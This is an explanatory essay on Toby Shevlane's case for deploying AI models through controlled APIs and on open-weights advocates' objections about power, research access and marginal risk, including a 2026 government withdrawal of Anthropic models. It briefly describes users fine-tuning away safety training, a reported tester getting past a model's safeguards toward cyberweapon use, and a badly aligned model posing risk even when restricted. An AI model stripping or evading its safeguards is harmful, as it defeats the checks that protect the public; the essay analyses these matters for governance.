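# Open-model advocates' objections to Toby Shevlane's structured access

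## What structured access is and how Shevlane argued for it

Structured access is a way of deploying an AI system in which the developer controls how people interact with it, to limit harmful use, modification and copying. Toby Shevlane named the approach and argued for it in *Structured Access* (2022), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. The main alternative is to publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and change the model. People who favour publishing them object that structured access concentrates power in a few companies, limits independent research and guards against risks that nobody has compared with a baseline.

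Shevlane wrote the chapter at the University of Oxford, where his doctorate was on the spread of risky AI systems. He was also working part-time at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. He later studied tests for dangerous capabilities at Google DeepMind and then co-founded Mantic, a London company that builds AI to forecast world events (Tech.eu, *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*, 2025).

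### Publish, withhold or offer an interface

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a GovAI post that summarises the chapter, Shevlane describes three options for a developer that has trained a powerful model. The developer can publish the weights, which lets outsiders study the model and build on it, but the developer often does not know how they are using it. It can withhold the model, as labs had done with many of the most capable systems of the preceding year, but then outside researchers cannot examine the model for safety and nobody benefits from it. Or it can keep the weights on its own computers and offer an application programming interface (API), through which a user's software sends inputs to the model and receives outputs.

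In this debate, an open model is one whose weights are widely available for download, even if its code and training data are not public. Any other model is closed. Developers still differ on whether to release their models openly, even very large ones. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, announced in *Inkling* (2026) the full weights of a 975-billion-parameter model so that people could adapt it as they liked.

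Shevlane's recurring example of the third option is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI put behind an API in 2020. OpenAI had commercial reasons for this, as he grants, but it also feared that people with their own copies would use them to mass-produce disinformation.

### Two kinds of control

Shevlane divides the controls used in structured access into two kinds. Use controls limit who may use a system, how, and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. To keep its language model from giving medical diagnoses, for example, it could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. They include keeping the weights and training code private, defending the servers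 against theft, and capping the number of queries so that a customer cannot cheaply train an imitation on the model's outputs.

OpenAI treated using GPT-3 to extract keywords from a passage as generally safe, banned spam, and judged tools for writing social media posts case by case. Because every query passed through OpenAI's own computers, the company could watch for violations and cut off the customer responsible.

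The controls can also work in layers, without any change to the model. Suppose an outside company wants to build a chatbot that answers only mathematics questions. Its software can insert each user's question into a template containing a few sample exchanges, including a polite refusal to answer a question about the 1996 presidential election. GPT-3 continues the pattern, so it may refuse other off-topic questions too. OpenAI sees the template with each question, so it could notice if the company loosened the restrictions.

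Structured access is an older idea than AI, and Shevlane compares it to laboratories that print DNA to order. The laboratories keep the printers, send customers only the DNA, and screen orders to avoid helping anyone build a bioweapon.

### Why partial disclosure fails

The definition relies on the idea that software is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and pass on a file of weights, and on the right computer they can also use it to finish an essay or sort posts by political category. Shevlane proposes separating the two, so that people can use the tool without getting the information they would need to recreate it. He compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

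Shevlane was writing during a discussion about "publication norms", in which researchers asked which parts of their work to share. He thinks that question is too narrow. Holding back some facts works well for medical records or a country's warhead count, because each fact can stay private on its own. A model is more like a set of instructions with many uses, good and bad. People need a certain amount of information to run it at all, and once they have that, they can do anything with it.

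Shevlane uses the example of DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft researchers. The researchers worried that its replies were often offensive or biased, so they published the model without the code that produces text. Some users therefore couldn't generate replies, while others could find substitute code online and use the full chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane allows that people willing to look for the code may be more responsible on average, but he calls withholding it an imprecise and insecure way to control use. DialoGPT is an easy case for him to criticize because the missing code was replaceable. His view has more general support in the fact that withholding no other obvious part would have worked better, since no subset of the files produces the polite replies without the rude ones.

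Shevlane puts GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in the same class. OpenAI at first released only the smaller versions because it expected them to write less convincing fake news. They were also worse at everything else, and users could modify them freely. He considers this selective disclosure, not structured access.

### The argument in five premises

Shevlane does not number his steps. Put in order, they come to this:

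1. Some AI capabilities are dangerous if they are widely available.
2. Users who hold the weights can remove a model's safeguards.
3. A developer cannot undo the release of weights, but it can narrow or withdraw access through an API.
4. An API can preserve most of the beneficial use and research that open release would allow.
5. Outside governance can check the power that an API gives the developer.

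The conclusion is that developers of models with dangerous capabilities should offer controlled access and keep the weights private.

Shevlane's chapter gives **Premise 1** the least support. He mentions disinformation and facial recognition, and says people might rework a safe system into a harmful one through malice, carelessness, or economic or military competition. He does not estimate how much harm an open GPT-3 would have added to what people could already do without it. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) are more specific about which capabilities count. They list nine, including cyber-offence, manipulation and help with acquiring weapons, and are concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They advise treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough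 for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it applies them harmfully without anyone intending it. They write that a developer would need very strong controls against misuse to deploy such a model, and cite Shevlane's structured access work. Their approach assesses what a model can do, but because it assumes misuse, it does not show how much worse off the world would be if the weights were public.

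**Premise 2** is mostly technical. Even if a developer carefully trains a model to avoid harmful behaviour, a user with the weights can fine-tune it (train the finished model further) to add an ability the developer left out or remove a safeguard the developer put in. If the training code and data are also public, the user can repeat the training with different data or without the penalty for unsafe behaviour.

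Shevlane reviews three lines of work on making a local copy of a model resist tampering. One trains a smaller, simpler model that imitates the original and is harder to fine-tune. Another adds extra weights that make no difference until somebody changes them, at which point the model's performance collapses. A third encrypts the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key. Shevlane still calls controlling a local copy an "uphill struggle". The developer cannot see what users do with it, and Shevlane does not guarantee that these methods would stop a determined attacker from recovering the model. He therefore prefers the cloud, where the user never has a copy. He accepts local copies where there is no alternative, as in a self-driving car that cannot count on an internet connection. He also admits that running a cloud service may be too expensive for a university laboratory,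 and suggests a shared hub that would host models for many developers.

**Premise 3** draws on the Collingridge dilemma from technology policy, which holds that people can still change a technology's course early on, before they know its effects, but by the time the effects are clear, it is too entrenched to change. Shevlane argues that an API makes this later problem less severe. If a model turns out to do serious harm, the developer can retract a capability, tighten the rules or switch off access, even if it did not predict the harm. A developer that has published the weights cannot do this, and the people who received them can pass them on to anyone. Shevlane and colleagues later developed this idea into a procedure in which a developer widens a model's exposure step by step as evidence of its safety accumulates. They also warn that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could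 pose extreme risk even in a restricted deployment, which limits the whole approach.

Reversibility also means that a developer can loosen restrictions as well as tighten them. Shevlane reported that OpenAI was keen to stop customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3. In November 2022, OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

Some evidence supports **Premise 4**. By the time of the GovAI post, researchers had used the API to test GPT-3's truthfulness and study its biases, and OpenAI had begun to let customers fine-tune the model and obtain embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent text. These examples show that an API supports research on a model's behaviour, but not that it supports most research, and Shevlane wanted interfaces that would give approved researchers deeper access. The 2023 paper mentions in passing that a developer's own staff have deeper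 access than an API can provide.

Premise 4 is also in some tension with the modification controls, because giving customers more freedom to fine-tune a closed model may make it easier for them to train its safeguards away. Shevlane answered in the chapter that the developer would vet proposed modifications first, so the protection depends on how well the developer vets them.

**Premise 5** is that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access or make the decisions themselves. This is Shevlane's reply to an objection he anticipated, that structured access centralises power in AI companies.

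### The open-model side

Most of the criticism came after the chapter, and most of it attacks API-only release in general without naming Shevlane. It applies to his argument only where he relies on a premise that the critics reject.

Organisations that advocate open models include EleutherAI, a research group that trains and publishes language models; Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download; Mozilla, best known for the Firefox browser; and the Open Source Initiative, which decides which software licences count as open source. Meta was also among them in 2024, when its Llama 2 was one of the best-known open models. People from all five, counting Mozilla's AI company as part of Mozilla, wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) with academics, though the 25 authors did not speak for their employers. A foundation model is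 a large general-purpose model on which others build applications.

Two of the academics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, are important throughout the debate, and they support openness with reservations. The 2024 paper qualifies the benefits of openness (for example, some kinds of research need training data as well as weights) and treats some of the risks as real.

Kapoor and colleagues begin from five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones:

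- **Broader access.** Nearly anyone can obtain the weights. Developers can try to restrict who gets them, but such restrictions are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023.
- **Greater customisability.** Users can adapt the model in more ways, and more cheaply, than a closed developer permits.
- **Local use.** People can adapt and run the model on their own hardware, without sending data to the developer.
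- **No way to rescind access.** The developer can ask hosting sites to stop further downloads, but existing copies stay where they are.
- **Weak monitoring.** The developer does not see what users do with the model, although companies that host it for others may be able to help.

Much of this agrees with Shevlane. Kapoor and colleagues write that customisability lets users fine-tune away a model's safety training, which is premise 2, and that "open release of model weights is irreversible", which is the first half of premise 3. They qualify both points, noting that users can also strip safeguards from a closed model if its developer offers fine-tuning, and that developers can block misuse through an API "in theory". So they deny that putting a model behind an API is enough to make it safe.

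Shevlane and the advocates of open models draw different conclusions from the same features, such as local use and customisability. For Shevlane, local use means that a developer cannot supervise a model running on somebody else's computer. Kapoor and colleagues see the developer's absence as an advantage for users in healthcare or finance, who may need to keep confidential records away from any outside company. The two sides also disagree about customisability, because it lets users remove safeguards but also lets them reject one company's view of what a model should say.

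Critics who say that API access concentrates power dispute premise 5 because they doubt that outside governance will restrain the developer. Those concerned about research dispute premise 4, arguing that important kinds of study need the weights themselves. The argument from marginal risk, the extra risk that a release adds compared with a stated baseline, is an objection to premise 1. It is also an objection to inferring restriction from premises 1, 2 and 3, because releasing a model that is dangerous, easy to strip of its safeguards and impossible to recall may still add little to what people could already do.

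## Who decides: the objection that API access concentrates power

When a model is available only through an API, the company that trained it decides who may use it and what it will refuse to do, unless outsiders step in. Advocates of open models call this a concentration of power, a phrase that covers three separate complaints. Kapoor and colleagues argued for each of them in 2024 while listing the benefits of open models. Shevlane's 2022 reply to the charge of centralisation discusses only one of the three at length.

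### Three complaints under one name

One complaint is that the developer of a closed model alone decides how it may behave. People increasingly get information through these models, as they do through social media, so Kapoor and colleagues think the people affected should have some say in the rules. A company that builds on a model can overrule the original developer if it has the weights. This benefits the company directly but its users only indirectly, since a patient who talks to a hospital's chatbot is then subject to the hospital's rules instead of the developer's. Still, open weights let more organizations set rules, so a patient who dislikes one chatbot's rules may find another chatbot.

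Advocates also object that API access concentrates market power. Few organisations can afford to train a large model. Training Meta's Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate would cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud rates. If the weights are public, smaller firms can skip that cost and compete to sell applications, which makes it harder for a leading model developer to also dominate the products built on models. But Kapoor and colleagues think open weights are unlikely to reduce the dominance of a few suppliers in the markets for computing power and specialised chips. They add that open developers usually don't see users' queries and feedback, which closed developers can use to improve their models.

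The remaining complaint is that many applications depend on one model and may fail together. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws in Intel and ARM-based processors that put many computers at risk at once. Because users can customise open models more, applications built on them may behave less alike. This is the weakest of the three complaints, because Kapoor and colleagues present correlated failures among foundation models as a conjecture, and many adapted copies of one popular open model may still inherit its flaws. Variety depends on having several good models to start from, whether open or closed.

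### Shevlane's reply: put the decisions under someone else

In the chapter, Shevlane addresses the worry about who sets the rules, namely that developers will make bad decisions about access, especially when they are selling it, and that nobody can hold them to account. He says little about market share and nothing about many applications failing together.

Shevlane first points out that a developer can control the interface without having the final say over the rules. The law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children, and shops enforce it at the till. Similarly, a government that restricts some use of AI could require developers not to undermine the restriction through their APIs. It could also set standards for which capabilities developers offer, in what form and to whom, or independent civil society bodies could set those standards instead.

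Shevlane suggests a shared repository for laboratories without their own cloud service, which he calls "GitHub for structured access" after the website where programmers share code. A supervising body would employ experts to decide who gets access to what, apply common standards and monitor compliance. This would take the decision away from the company with a commercial interest in the model. The repository would also help small laboratories, which is the closest the chapter comes to addressing the complaint about markets. However, it could increase the danger of common failure, because one bad rule, outage or theft could affect every model it held.

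### Freedom, power and immunity

Shevlane then questions whether open release distributes power at all. He borrows the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between a freedom, which lets its holder do something, and a power, which lets its holder change what other people may do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it as they like but no say over how anyone else uses it. Open release therefore gives nobody the power to set common rules, and Shevlane concludes that the only way to share that power is to embed structured access in wider governance.

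He makes the same distinction about the word "democratisation". It can mean that many people are able to use a technology, or that they decide together how developers design and deploy it. Open release lets more people use the technology but may undermine collective decisions about it, because limits on its use are hard to enforce against people who have their own copies.

Shevlane leaves out another of Hohfeld's categories, the immunity, which is protection from someone else's power. People who hold a model's weights have something close to an immunity in practice, because the developer cannot switch off their copy, retire it or impose new refusals on it. So a freedom to modify the model does weaken the developer's power over them, even though it gives them no power over others.

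Shevlane could accept this and still object. Open release destroys the developer's power over the model, so no regulator or assembly of citizens can have that power either. Whether people think this is a good trade-off will depend on whether they mainly fear the company or other users. The immunity also covers only the model already on the user's computer, and the developer may keep the next one closed.

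### Who gains from wide availability

Finally, Shevlane argues that the weak may not gain most when a technology is available to everyone. If handcuffs become widely available, the police benefit because they have legal authority to arrest people, which nobody else acquires. Likewise, an employee cannot ask to use an AI surveillance system on the boss. Shevlane calls the handcuffs analogy crude and says the subject needs much more discussion.

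The analogy suits tools useful mainly to people with authority, such as workplace surveillance systems, but it suits a general language model less well. A small firm can use one to write software or translate documents without having authority over anybody, and Kapoor and colleagues note that people have adapted open models to work better in other languages.

Shevlane also needs to show that an API would do better. An employer who can afford to run a surveillance system can probably afford to rent one, so structured access helps the employee only if the access rules keep such customers out. Shevlane thinks they could. His example is a developer refusing governments that want AI for political repression, but a developer would find it harder to refuse the government of the country it operates in.

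### If nobody builds the governance

Shevlane describes outside governance only as a possibility: governments could set standards, and an expert body could run the repository. He accepts that without such governance the developer keeps the power, so his answer to the charge of centralisation fails if that governance never arrives. The remaining defence is that a model is dangerous enough to justify leaving the power with one company. That may be true of some models, but it is a different argument and depends on evidence about the danger.

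Shevlane could also argue that keeping a model closed is reversible, since a developer can still publish it later, once good rules exist or the danger looks small. This is a real advantage of waiting. But in the meantime the developer gains customers and political influence, which it can use to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

### What openness distributes

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, developed Shevlane's point about democratisation in *Democratising AI* (2023). They found people using the word for four goals. Democratising use means letting more people use AI, and democratising development means letting more people help build it. Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI companies make, for instance through taxes or a promise to give away very large windfalls. Democratising governance means letting more people influence decisions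 about AI, including decisions about the other three goals.

Open release plainly helps with use and development. It may help with profits if more companies can earn money from a model, though it does not redistribute what the largest ones earn. It helps governance least, because one company usually makes the decision to publish on its own, and that decision binds everyone else because nobody can reverse it. Seger and colleagues give governance the main role in settling conflicts among the goals, since people might collectively choose to restrict some capability. Keeping the weights private behind an API does no more for democratic governance than publishing them if the company consults nobody in either case.

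David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West take a third position in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 article in *Nature*. They argue that openness alone does not reduce the concentration of power in AI. They focus on the data, labour, software frameworks and computing power needed to build and run a model. Large companies dominate much of this, and they can benefit from other people's open work. Meta and Google, for example, created PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two best-known frameworks for building models, and outsiders who use them produce work that fits easily into those companies' own systems.

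Widder, Whittaker and West accept that the most open systems let outsiders examine, reuse and extend a model. Like Shevlane, they deny that making something available is enough to share power. But they do not recommend APIs instead, and they warn that powerful companies use claims about both safety and openness to shape policy in their own favour. Their argument is strongest on markets, where Kapoor and colleagues largely agree with them. It is weaker on control over how a model behaves, because a hospital that can change what a model refuses to do has gained some control even if it rents the computers from Amazon.

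### The June 2026 withdrawal

In June 2026 the US government took control of access to Anthropic's two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had just released and was serving from its own computers. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

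Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, Tech Policy Press reported. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had got past Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with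 comparable abilities.

The order was in one respect the public oversight that Shevlane wanted, since a public authority overruled a developer about who could use its model. The API also worked as he said it would, because Anthropic could withdraw the models quickly and later restore them. But Shevlane hoped that regulation would make access decisions more legitimate and uniform, and the order did neither. The government did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public comment, and he calls the result "standardless". He also doubts that export law clearly covers remote use of a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers.

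Only days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model found unacceptably risky in an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His proposal is much closer to Shevlane's than what followed.

The wider policy had similar defects. President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, points out that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models, but argues that the administration's later actions amount to licensing anyway. Before the dispute with Anthropic began, Heath (2026) had criticised the order in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* for relying on broad executive discretion and seeking to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

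CNBC reported in July that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approved releases. By October the administration had not published its framework for these decisions, and Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was unclear which models the framework covered or even who had access to it.

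The critics' fear of dependence fits the episode at least as well. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered people defending computer networks in partner countries. In *Mozilla President* (2026), Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, wrote that the ban had unnerved governments and companies around the world. He concluded that one government could cut off technology that others use, and that countries such as Canada should build on open models instead. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) predicted that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI.

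Kapoor and colleagues worried in 2024 about dependence on a developer with unilateral control. In June the developer lost control too, and its customers depended on a government that most of the foreign customers could not vote for.

Open weights would have protected those customers, since a hospital abroad could have kept using its own copy of Fable 5. But anyone who had found the weakness Sacks described could have kept using the model too. If his account is right, the power to withdraw the model was worth having, even though the government used it badly. If Anthropic's is right, customers around the world lost two models for more than two weeks with little gain in safety. Either way, Shevlane's premise that outside governance can check the developer also requires a check on whoever does the governing.

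### The open letter of July 2026

Six weeks after the order, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging American policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open weights, and thought the concern reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5. A week after publication, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said 35 companies had signed. Microsoft's updated copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

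All three complaints about concentrated power appear in the letter. The signatories argue that open weights let customers adapt models to their own needs, that they increase competition and keep customers from being locked in to one supplier, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They do not mention Shevlane, but they concede much of his premise about reversibility, acknowledging that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They conclude that governments should not prohibit open weights. Shevlane mainly asked what a responsible developer should do, so someone could agree with the letter and still think that a particular developer should keep a particular model private.

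Many of the letter's signatories stood to gain from wider adoption of open models. Shepard (2026) observed in *Fortune* that it could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. Microsoft rents out the computers that people use to run models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups, many of which want cheap models. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the letter, notes that both investors signed, as did the American Innovators Network, a lobby group whose founding they led.

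Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell leading closed models, were not among the letter's first signatories. By 3 August, OpenAI and Google had signed but Anthropic had not. OpenAI's and Google's signatures suggest that a company can endorse the letter without changing how it releases its own best models.

A commercial interest is a reason to check claims that suit the people making them, though it does not make those claims wrong. The letter's signatories, who include Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, say that open weights create rivalry in chips as well as in models. Kapoor and colleagues had concluded that open weights were unlikely to reduce concentration in specialised hardware, and the letter contains no evidence against that conclusion.

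Mozilla had a less obvious stake, although it too makes open-source AI tools. Its technology chief writes in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) that Mozilla is very different from many of the other signatories and does not always agree with them. It signed because it shared the letter's view that openness may be one of the most important routes to AI safety and security.

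Krikorian's argument goes further than the letter and comes close to that of Widder, Whittaker and West. He reports that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only about four per cent of the money. In his view, power is moving from the model to the software around it, which controls what an application can access, remember and do. He compares users of closed software of this kind to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the tractors' software. A company could therefore download a model freely and still find it hard to leave the supplier of the surrounding software. He advises developers to keep that software open too, to store their accumulated data in a form they can move, and to have a second model ready to switch to.

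## What outside researchers can study without the weights

Shevlane did not want private weights to shut researchers out, and he cited research on GPT-3's truthfulness and biases done through the API as evidence that they need not. In the GovAI post, he argued that universities could no longer afford to compete in training the largest models, so companies should train them and academics should study how they work. He thought the companies needed this help because no lab working alone could understand every safety problem in such a model or persuade users to trust it.

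Much of this work is interpretability, research on what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It requires more access than exchanging text with the model, and Shevlane suggested several ways to provide it. Researchers could send the developer a program for an interpretability test, and the developer would run it on the model and return the results. Developers could offer checkpoints, copies of the model saved at earlier stages of training, so that outsiders could study how its abilities developed. Approved researchers could have special logins that gave them deeper access than customers have, if they agreed not to share anything that would help someone copy the model.

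In the chapter, Shevlane leaves open whether researchers with this access could examine single neurons, or only the activity of whole layers, without learning enough to rebuild the model. He adds that governments could require developers to allow a minimum level of interpretability testing.

### What an ordinary API hides

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that several kinds of research on interpretability, security and safety need the weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) make the case in more detail in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They define a closed model strictly, as a system that takes in text, outputs text and hides everything in between. Researchers can't study the internal states of such a model, and even ordinary testing is harder.

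Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a model can tell that a camper without a pillow could stuff an old sweater with leaves, but not with water. The researcher needs to compare the probabilities the model gives to "leaves" and "water", because neither word may be its first choice. Some APIs report probabilities for the words a model produces, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and its contemporary Jurassic-1 that reports them for words the user chooses. The researcher could ask the model which word fits better, but that partly tests how well it answers questions about sentences.

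An API also usually delivers a product built around a model. The developer may add hidden instructions to every query, filter the answers or let the model search the web. If one product outperforms another, an outsider cannot tell whether the model is the reason. Someone with the weights can run the model without these additions.

Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are good enough for some purposes. One harmful answer proves that a system can give harmful answers. A mathematician can use a closed model to look for a proof, because other people can check the proof without the model. Researchers who study how AI affects the public should usually study the products that the public uses. By this standard, Shevlane's GPT-3 examples are reasonably good evidence of what one system did at one time, but much weaker evidence of why it did it.

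### When the developer retires the model

OpenAI announced on a Monday in March 2023 that it would shut down Codex, its model for writing computer code, that Thursday (23 March, according to the news site The Decoder). Kapoor and Narayanan objected in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They had found 96 papers whose abstracts mentioned Codex, and thought this was probably an undercount. If a researcher repeated one of those studies on a newer model and got a different result, nobody could tell whether the original study was wrong or the change of model had caused the difference.

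After complaints, OpenAI said researchers could keep using Codex for a "limited period", but didn't say how long. Researchers had to fill in a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified. Kapoor and Narayanan added that OpenAI kept fixed versions of its newer models available for only three months.

The European Open Source AI Index uses the Codex case to argue that reproducible research needs strictly open models. The case does not establish this, because a developer can keep an old model available through an API if it pays to run it. But in 2026 Michaelov and colleagues knew of no developer that let users choose an exact version, committed to keeping it available and gave them reason to trust the commitment. Versions can differ greatly. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both of those GPT-3.5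 versions are no longer available. Open models reduce this risk only if researchers keep their own copies, because a host can also update or remove a file.

The Codex case shows a drawback of the reversibility that Shevlane values. A developer that can withdraw a dangerous model can also withdraw a harmless one that a hundred papers depend on. The developer could limit the disruption by keeping the model open to researchers after closing it to the public, as OpenAI offered to do, but they would need to know how long their access would last.

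### Safeguards and gatekeepers

A closed model's safety measures can block research as well as misuse. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a 2022 project that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. The researchers used models without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the speech they wanted to study. People who test the safeguards themselves also risk being mistaken for attackers by the developer. In *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) surveyed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that such researchers could lose their accounts when developers enforced their terms of service, and that few developers had an adequate appeals process.

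A special login could switch the filters off, but the developer would still decide who gets one. Harrington and Vermeulen warn that developers can favour research that fits their own priorities or threatens their business less. A company could build an excellent research interface and still turn away the person most likely to embarrass it, whereas nobody needs permission to study a model they have downloaded. Shevlane's answer is again outside governance, which depends on someone setting it up.

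The critics also concede that some research requires more than the weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers have to compare a model with its training data to learn whether it amplifies the biases in the data or merely repeats them. Researchers also need the data to interpret ordinary test scores, because a model may do well on questions it saw in training. Most open models come without their data. Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as exceptions that also include the training code and checkpoints. For some questions, a closed developer that let researchers search its training data would be more useful than an open one that published only weights.

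### GovAI's answer: a research API

GovAI's main response was Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), which Shevlane advised on but did not co-write. Bucknall and Trager accept that closed release makes outside research harder, and try to work out the least access each kind of research needs.

Access can be sorted into five categories: sampling, fine-tuning, inspecting, modifying and background information. Sampling means sending prompts and collecting answers, perhaps with the probability of each word. Inspecting means reading the numbers inside the model, and modifying means changing them while it runs. Background information includes the training data, checkpoints and related models of different sizes.

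Bucknall and Trager then examined 66 papers on AI safety. Thirty came from a search of work published since 2020 by five organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other 36 cited those papers. In 32 papers, the researchers studied a model that they or their employer had built. Another 22 used open models, six used an API, and six mixed several kinds of access. None of the 25 papers on interpretability or the 19 on alignment (making models behave as people want) relied on an API alone. APIs were more useful for evaluation, where five of the 15 papers that tested models' abilities or safety relied on one.

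These numbers are skewed towards the interests of the companies where the search began, and they leave out research that people gave up on. Bucknall and Trager's interviews with 12 researchers help with the second problem. Seven of the researchers, all based at universities, said access could decide which projects they pursued. One researcher could not study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour without a practical way to fine-tune it.

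Eight of the 12 interviewees complained that developers disclosed too little about their models. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who had attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, and learned after publication that the model had received no such training. But interviewees thought researchers could still do plenty of useful evaluation with prompts and answers alone. Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are, but they do show that limited access was stopping some research.

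Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers build research APIs. Approved researchers could see word probabilities, have more control over how the model picks words, fine-tune it, use families of related models, learn more about training and keep using old versions. Only the most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive access. A board independent of the developer's own research could choose among applicants, or an outside organisation could act as an intermediary. These APIs would deal with the Codex problem and with many of the obstacles to ordinary testing. But the proposal leaves out inspecting and modifying a model's internals, because Bucknall and Trager considered the information too sensitive and the methods too immature. It therefore does not meet the interpretability objection, and in this respect it offers less than Shevlane suggested a year earlier.

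How much that omission mattered in 2023 is debatable. Seger and other colleagues wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that interpretability researchers need full or nearly full access to a model, but that lacking access to the largest models was not yet holding them back because their methods were not yet "computationally doable" at that scale. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees used the same words, so the two reports may rest on one researcher's opinion. Bucknall and Trager also note, however, that most interpretability research at the time used very small models.

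The claim looks weaker in 2026. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) cites work on open models in which methods that use a model's internals found harmful behaviour that prompting had missed. Some open models are now very large, including one that Thinking Machines Lab released in 2026. Success on open models does not prove that the same methods would work on the best closed ones, but they are worth trying there, and outsiders cannot do so without the developer's help.

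### One experiment under different kinds of access

A researcher might notice that a model tends to agree with users who state a wrong answer, and want to find and change the internal activity responsible. One method is to ask the model the same question twice, once with the user's wrong answer in the prompt and once without. The researcher records the activations (the numbers that the model's internal units produce) during each run, then copies some of them from the second run into the first. If the model stops agreeing with the user, the activations that were replaced probably help to cause the behaviour.

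With an ordinary API, the researcher can measure how often the model gives in, across thousands of questions and many wordings. If the developer offers fine-tuning, the researcher can also train the model to disagree more often. But the researcher can't see the activations, and the behavior may come from a hidden instruction to be agreeable rather than from the model itself.

The research API that Bucknall and Trager propose would let the researcher work on a version of the model that does not change. The researcher could use the model's probabilities to measure how far a user's claim pushes it towards the wrong answer, even when it still gives the right one. Comparing related models from before and after fine-tuning might show when the tendency appeared. The researcher still could not copy activations from one run to the other, so the cause would remain a guess.

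Shevlane's remote test could fill this gap. The researcher would send code for the whole experiment, and the developer would return a list of the activations that changed the answer. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees disagreed about whether such tests could protect the developer's secrets. One thought researchers could map parts of a model without seeing the numbers, while another thought the map would reveal much of the model's design. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could approximately reconstruct the weights. A developer would therefore have to limit what each test returns, or the research interface would start to weaken the controls on modification and reproduction.

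With downloaded weights, a researcher can run the entire experiment, repeat it years later and give a sceptic the identical model. This takes powerful computers, although Michaelov and colleagues point to public services in the United States and Europe that let researchers inspect the internals of widely used open models remotely and for free. These services show that remote experiments are practical, but not that a developer could run them safely on a secret model, because the weights of the models they host are already public. Even with the weights, a researcher studying why a model agrees with users cannot trace that behaviour to particular training examples without the training data, or assume that a closed model does it for the same reason.

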